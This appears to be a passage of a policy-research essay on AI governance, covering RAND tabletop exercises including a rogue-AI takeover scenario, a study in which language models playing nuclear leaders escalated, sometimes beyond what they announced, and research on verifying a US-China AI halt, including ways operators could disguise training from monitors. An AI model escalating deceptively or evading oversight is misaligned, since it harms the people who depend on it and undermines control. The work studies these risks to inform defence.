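*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in the exercise often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. Some also suggested giving the companies access to government data, including classified data. They disagreed more sharply about China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to hinder China's project or speed up America's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

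Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. The choice therefore depended on the same two quantities as in RAND's game-theory models, the value of coming first and the harm risked. The exercise shows that both matter to people who advise on policy, but it does not measure either. Participants also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

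Robot Insurgency begins with hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. All four groups tried to work out who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers would be very hard to combine. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

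Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. But participants did not know which systems they could shut down, which infrastructure to disconnect first or how to coordinate with the companies involved, some of which were abroad. Any plan for an off switch would have to settle these questions. Two groups also discussed how the public should respond. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

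In the second turn, all four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. This is encouraging for advocates of a coordinated halt, because many people in the American security community might have refused to cooperate. However, the facilitator had just told the groups that a rogue AI was definitely to blame. In a real crisis, officials might spend the most important days suspecting China, and so be less willing to call Beijing.

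*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether AI transforms the biological threat or merely adds to it, and whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Early warning is useful whichever side is right in these debates, which may help explain why it came first.

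RAND Europe and its partners used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals use a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. When a rival then released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, which supports Barnett and Scher's argument for building the infrastructure for a halt beforehand.

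### AI models as national leaders

Researchers can also have AI models play the leaders. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating further by accident, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

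At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level or went beyond it:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
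| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was. Both of its all-out wars happened because the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. When a crisis became serious, Claude often went further than it had announced, but it always stopped short of all-out war.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, while its win rate rose from zero to three-quarters. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, a safety test without time pressure could have given a misleading picture of this model.

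No model chose any of the eight concession options. But the scoring rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. A model that showed restraint could therefore lose, even if restraint would have saved millions of lives in a real war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. No model chose to use them in more than 1.9 per cent.

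These figures are hard to compare with Payne's because a model could escalate on any turn, and Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is still well below Payne's rates, so the differences in rules, models and scenarios probably matter too.

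Both studies are better evidence about AI advisers than about human leaders. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than human security experts. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, an effect tested in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

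Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. Governments still risk letting a model influence which options reach a leader, even if a human makes the final decision. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. An official who consulted such a model once could mistake a chance answer for considered advice.

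Payne hopes that models could eventually play thousands of games to test theories of deterrence, if researchers first establish where the models reason like people. Playing more games would make the averages more precise without making the models more like people.

### How far to trust the results

Agreement across a few runs can give a false sense of certainty. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to work with China against a rogue AI. If only two-thirds of all such groups would reach that conclusion, four groups would still all reach it about one time in five. The groups were also not a random sample. RAND invited people who worked on AI or national security, and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

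Sponsors also write the crisis that participants respond to. In Robot Insurgency, the script had already spread the AI around the world, and many participants concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible at that point. A version in which officials discovered the AI on a single company's computers might have made containment look easier. RAND's donors for this work include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both of whom also fund research on AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, but the choice to study loss of control still affects which problems participants notice.

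The lack of Chinese officials is a more serious problem for questions about a halt. The participants in RAND's simulated meetings are all on the American side, so the exercises can show that American officials would want to contact Beijing, but not whether anyone there would answer, believe them or agree to act.

Players also face no real consequences. A participant who recommends shutting down part of the power grid will not have to explain the decision to patients whose hospital lost electricity. This could make players bolder than they would be in office, or more cooperative, since conceding to a rival in a game won't end their careers.

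Exercises cannot show how likely an outcome is. If 40 of 43 games ended in a race, it would not follow that a real race is 93 per cent likely, because every game would share the same rules and many of the same assumptions. Exercises are much better at finding gaps in preparation. When officials discover that they have no threshold for declaring an emergency or no list of systems to disconnect first, someone can check afterwards whether the gap is real, however unrealistic the players or the scenario were.

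Exercises could also provide better evidence about decisions if researchers varied one feature at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future Robot Insurgency exercises might be able to identify the attacker quickly. If RAND gave this ability to a random half of the groups, it could measure how much sooner they contacted Beijing than the other groups did.

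## Technical studies of verifying an AI agreement

The groups in RAND's exercises wanted to work with China against a rogue AI, but neither country would stop developing AI based only on the other's promise. Engineers don't need a crisis or a treaty to study how each country could check on the other, and some have recently measured how well such checks work. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 gives them specific rules to test.

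### What the draft agreement would limit

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and could admit other powers to it. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under a director-general would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Any country could join the agreement, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that didn't.

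The limits apply to the number of calculations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

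Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because they wanted to leave a margin for better training methods. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Under the draft agreement, owners would have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site. They would still own the chips and could use them to run existing models. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group could break the ban only very slowly. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

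Enforcement starts with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a project heading for superintelligence, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger clusters.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign this agreement today, and propose reaching it gradually. The United States and China would begin by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information. They would then set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems every year, and give notice of major training runs. Next they would test inspection methods and negotiate the limits before bringing the full agreement into force. The last stages are research on how to build superintelligence safely and, eventually, building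 it.

### Checking one data centre

Suppose a Chinese company owns a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s and declares that it runs only an existing chatbot there. The register would list the site's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected. The company would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would want to reach a site this large on the first day of the agreement, because it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

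Inspectors would compare the register with the manufacturers' sales records, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed inspections. They argue more broadly that physical access can often make up for immature technology.

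Inspectors might eventually be able to verify a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that manufacturers add this check through a software update, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several servers could narrow down the position. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the result is typically precise only to the country level.

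The main weakness of timing checks is the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. Researchers have begun testing related methods, including one in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), but the evidence that timing checks would work against a hostile government still comes largely from analysis of their design.

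Inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are, and one way to find out is to repeat some of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors pick random prompts from a chatbot's records and run them again. For permitted training, they would pick two successive saved versions of the model and repeat the training between them. If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random samples would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

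Re-running a company's recorded work requires a computer that both countries trust with the company's secrets. Re-running cannot reveal work that the company never recorded, so inspectors would also have to show that the declared work left too little chip time for a banned training run.

They could also restrict the cables between chips. Training across many chips requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users, but could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

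### Tests of workload monitoring

Training a model draws power in a different pattern from running one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether the sensors already inside Nvidia chips could tell the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the other runs. Against disguises it had not seen before, it averaged about 92 per cent, but in the worst case it caught only 43 per cent.

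Even a small false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than inspectors can handle. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were secret training, this software would probably catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 306 other jobs, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The results assume that the operator cannot falsify the sensor readings, and preventing that would require more secure chips.

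Inspectors could use their own sensors to identify what a chip is being used for. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training that the software had not been trained on. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. Detection under the fourth ranged from 48 to 88 per cent, but rose to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule designed for it. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an evader would need more chips or more time.

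*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that uses recordings of permitted work only and flags anything that looks different, because software that learns from known ways of hiding training may miss a new one. In one day of testing on a single chip, the method found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

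The method depends on a recording that contains all the permitted work and nothing else. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, the monitor raises constant false alarms and inspectors notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run some training themselves to see whether the monitor raised an alarm. Kimpson tested a small model on one chip and did not include an operator who adapted to the monitor.

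One false alarm every 8.8 hours would also be too many for a large site, where separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but a practical system would still need stricter rules or fewer monitors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead looks for training in the power use of a whole data centre, though it uses modelled rather than recorded data.

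Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much extra work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. In simplified form, the limit is

hidden work = [declared work × (highest − lowest energy per unit) + uncertainty about other power use] / lowest energy per unit of hidden work.

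Suppose a company declares 100 units of work, each of which could honestly take between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. Inspectors then have to accept any reading up to 100 units of energy. If the company does the declared work with only 80, it has 20 left for hidden work. If each unit of hidden work takes 0.5 units of energy, the company can hide 40 units of work, even if inspectors know exactly how much energy everything else uses.

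Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. Re-running declared work and imposing other restrictions cut the figure to 5.9 per cent. In the data centre with 10,000 H100s, that would still equal 590 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

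### Investigating an alarm

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that a chip did something undeclared, perhaps because of an honest error or an ordinary change in the company's work. Inspectors would ask for the Chinese data centre's records, repeat the suspicious work and examine the code. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the company to switch the chips off.

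A dispute between governments would take longer. If the United States complained, China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The council must approve these inspections by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies as a further check, and a veto would itself look suspicious. But suspicion is much weaker evidence than an inspection, and the next step might be an airstrike, so a workable treaty would probably need to remove that veto.

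### Available now and later

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of development. The table sorts the main methods, assuming governments allow physical access.

| Task | Usable now or with small changes | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Sales records, chip counts, cameras | Chips that can prove their location to a hostile government |
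| Checking their use | Resident inspectors, slower cables, switching chips off | Tamper-proof monitors, trusted computers for re-running work |
| Finding secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | AI inspectors that reveal violations but no other secrets |

One design would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its work, and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls that would withstand a government that cheats in secret but fears exposure. They saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. These forecasts rest on design analysis and are weaker evidence than the tests of workload monitoring.

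### Why research is harder to watch

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, so that better methods don't undermine the training limit. The ban includes research on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why such a ban is hard to check. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size.

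Other facts make the task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so secret researchers would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors who reviewed the code of every large permitted training run could spot undeclared methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need hardly any people and can rely on copies of a model, which are easier to hide.

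Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most promising for finding secret projects. One model is the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks of their code. Other possibilities include resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, advance approval of research plans, and phone-free offices. Scher ranks these measures by informal judgement and gives no error rates.

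The draft agreement could greatly restrict scientific freedom. Its members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could keep track of where they worked. A professor who discovered a cheaper way to train a language model might break the law by explaining it to students. The professor might not know this in advance, because the technical body can change which research is allowed.

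Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression, or suppress legitimate research through careless rules. Automated checks could protect privacy by passing only suspicious cases to a person, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interviews. These safeguards would help in a country with independent courts, but in a dictatorship the researcher may fear the home government itself.

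### Hidden sites and distributed training

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft sets a deadline of 120 days for every cluster above the limit, but in its appendix they expect the smallest to take until the second year.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more cautious about power use, one of the main clues. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish it from other industrial sites, and a private generator could hide that draw from the power company. Satellite images and power records can fill each other's gaps, but neither is enough alone.

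A cheater could also divide the work among many small sites that train copies of the same model and occasionally exchange updates. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how the United States could find them. A site with 16 H100s uses about as much electricity as 20 American homes, day and night, so one with its own meter would stand out. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers ran perhaps 4,000 sites of a similar size, and the power company later reduced electricity theft by more than 80 per cent.

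Sites behind a larger customer's meter are harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American businesses use enough electricity to hide one. The table shows the number of these businesses that inspectors would have to visit at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one secret site within two years.

| Secret training run | Sites with 16 H100s | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
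| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The US workplace safety agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so inspecting enough sites to catch these runs is manageable. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, needs only one site for two years. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95 per cent of the 235,000 businesses over those two years, or about 112,000 a year. The draft's limit is therefore close to unenforceable against a single group willing to take two years, though a limit on much larger runs could be enforced.

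Parshall assumes that a visit always finds the hidden chips and that the electricity records are accurate. These assumptions suit a government searching for private offenders at home, but they are much less reliable when a government is hiding its own project and could falsify the records.

### Missing chips, military sites and the power to enforce

Governments would also have to find chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They suggest tracing sales, buying chips from their owners, and running sting operations on the black market. These methods should recover many scattered chips, but would work less well if the Chinese government had bought the smuggled chips and wanted to keep them. The problem becomes smaller over time because AI chips typically last only a few years.

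Military and intelligence agencies will resist foreign inspectors. The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visitors. This is sensible, but a government could declare its secret AI project a military site to get the lighter treatment. To address this, the draft requires AI chips to stay off if inspectors cannot verify their use, which armed forces that depend on AI might find unacceptable.

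The agreement would also concentrate power. The United States and China would receive all the monitoring data and could veto any change to the rules. A member could attack a project without the council's permission, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Since the council acts by consensus, an attacker with a seat on it could probably block any penalty. The draft forbids using an attack to seize territory or change a government, and requires a public explanation of any attack.

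Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a fair comparison for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But the vetoes protect the United States and China from each other much better than they protect everyone else.

### How quickly and how often inspectors must succeed

Detection, decision and action must together take less time than breakout, as with threats of sabotage. The draft gives the time clusters of different sizes need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and the figures in the other columns are scaled up from those.

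| H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

Models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, so passing that limit would not in itself be a disaster. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ FLOP and that a country has hidden 10,000 H100s, which gives it a breakout time of 117 days. Under the draft's procedure, getting an explanation and access to the site takes about six days. If leaders then needed a month to decide and ten days to stop the project, inspectors would have about 70 days to detect the training. With 100,000 hidden chips, the same procedure would be far too slow. Other countries would have to find a site that large before the training began, or agree on a response in advance.

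The necessary detection rate depends on what the cheater hopes to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, by which cheating is worthwhile only if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty).

If a government values successful cheating four times as much as it fears the penalty, inspectors need more than an 80 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If the ratio is 19 to 1, they need more than a 95 per cent chance. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage might well have a ratio that high.

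No single check has to be that good, because seven independent checks over 70 days, each with a 35 per cent chance of success, would give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But a disguise that works against a power sensor this week will probably work next week too, so repeating one method adds little. Satellite images, sales records and whistleblowers are more likely to detect what the others miss. The error rates that Kimpson and others have measured apply only to chips that inspectors have already found. Detection rates for hidden sites still come from models such as Parshall's.

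## Measurements of compute, national leads and defence

Inspectors have to decide how large a secret project to look for, and that size shrinks as developers learn to train capable models with fewer chips. Evaluators and AI companies now publish measurements of this trend. Other measurements track how far China is behind the United States in AI and how soon advanced hacking abilities reach models that anyone can download. These figures can replace some of the invented numbers in the earlier examples, but few measure exactly what a planner needs to know.

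### How far ahead American models are

Most estimates of the American lead compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models. This is a rough proxy that works because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored both kinds on one scale and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

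A lag measured this way depends on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight model. An average is steadier, and the research group Epoch AI calculated one for the period since January 2026 using its own general index of capability.

The lag also depends on the test. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally, so *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) from private ones. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* scored GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on an Epoch AI index of hacking skills.

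The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations.

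| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

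In the earlier example, an American project needed a lead of more than 15 months. Even the largest lag in the table is well short of that, which weakens the case for a US national project. It also means the United States could not pause alone for long before Chinese models caught up.

A lead in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability, though. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

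### Chips and hidden models

The American lead in hardware is much larger. AI chips need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's, and Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the overall gap roughly 200-fold. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times the supply and 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, which would still leave a gap of about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

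Chinese developers can also use foreign chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping American export controls, estimates that buying three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce before 2028 or 2029. Smuggled chips add an uncertain amount. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that the providers do not publish how much they rent out. Estimates of Chinese production therefore understate the compute that China can use.

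Other errors make China look stronger than it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Developers rarely reach peak speed, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs. Two data centres with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore do very different amounts of useful work.

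A country with far fewer chips than its rival can still train models that are nearly as good, because training one model takes only a small part of a large country's compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for 12 days. The remaining chips determine how many customers a country can serve, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many AI agents can work at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) therefore predicted that China would match American models while the United States kept its advantage in total compute.

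That advantage would matter more if AI systems took over AI research, because chips would then determine how many AI researchers each country could run. The hardware gap therefore supports the case for a US national project better than the model gap does. It could also help a coordinated halt, since the United States has something valuable to offer in negotiations and inspectors would have fewer Chinese chips to account for.

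A Chinese developer that uses distillation to imitate an American model may reach a similar score without being able to produce the next advance itself. American agencies accuse several Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker models to imitate and steal. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing alone than the table suggests.

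Unreleased models distort the comparison in the other direction. If an American company keeps its best system private for three months while its Chinese rival releases its own immediately, a real gap of six months looks like three. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the scores earlier in private.

### How long a compute limit stays useful

A limit on training compute works only while dangerous systems need more compute than it allows. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute.

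Such an estimate requires a way to compare models evaluated on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on a method by Ho and colleagues that resembles the scoring of school examinations. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, and places them all on one scale. It can therefore compare an old model evaluated only on easy tests with a new one evaluated only on hard tests, provided that enough other models were evaluated on both kinds.

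Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today. At sixfold gains, the requirement after *t* years is

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ.

That gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The result depends heavily on the rate, and other researchers have found quite different rates. The MIRI Technical Governance Team estimated catch-up progress at 60-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in small models. They combined training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

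| Annual gain | After one year | After two | After three | Time to fall below 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last column uses the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

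The figure may be low partly because the models tested were so small. Many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations but fourfold at 10²⁵. This pattern makes a halt more workable, because a secret project with few chips would gain less from recent advances than a large company does. But Patel and Han also found that most of the improvement came from data, so a ban on research would have to cover preparing training data as well as developing new algorithms.

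Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A rule that applied only to training runs above that size would have missed these models.

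Kaplan also thinks outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind the largest models. A constant error would not change the trend that Ho and colleagues measured, but if the overestimate grew each year, the true gain would be more than sixfold.

A regulator could measure a model's abilities instead of its compute. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The later rate is based on less than a year of data.

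Loss is a poor measure of the finished system's capability, however. In Kaplan's figures, cited by Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only 137. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including capability scores and tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors.

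Any limit that does not restrict research has a further weakness, because companies would keep discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this an overhang. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, a company that broke the limit after two years could get 36 times as much from its chips as when the limit began, and so could a thief who copied its methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour such limits because they consider the delay valuable, but they would also restrict research.

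Running a model gets cheaper too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Once somebody releases such a model, inspecting data centres will do little to control its use.

### AI-accelerated research and breakout time

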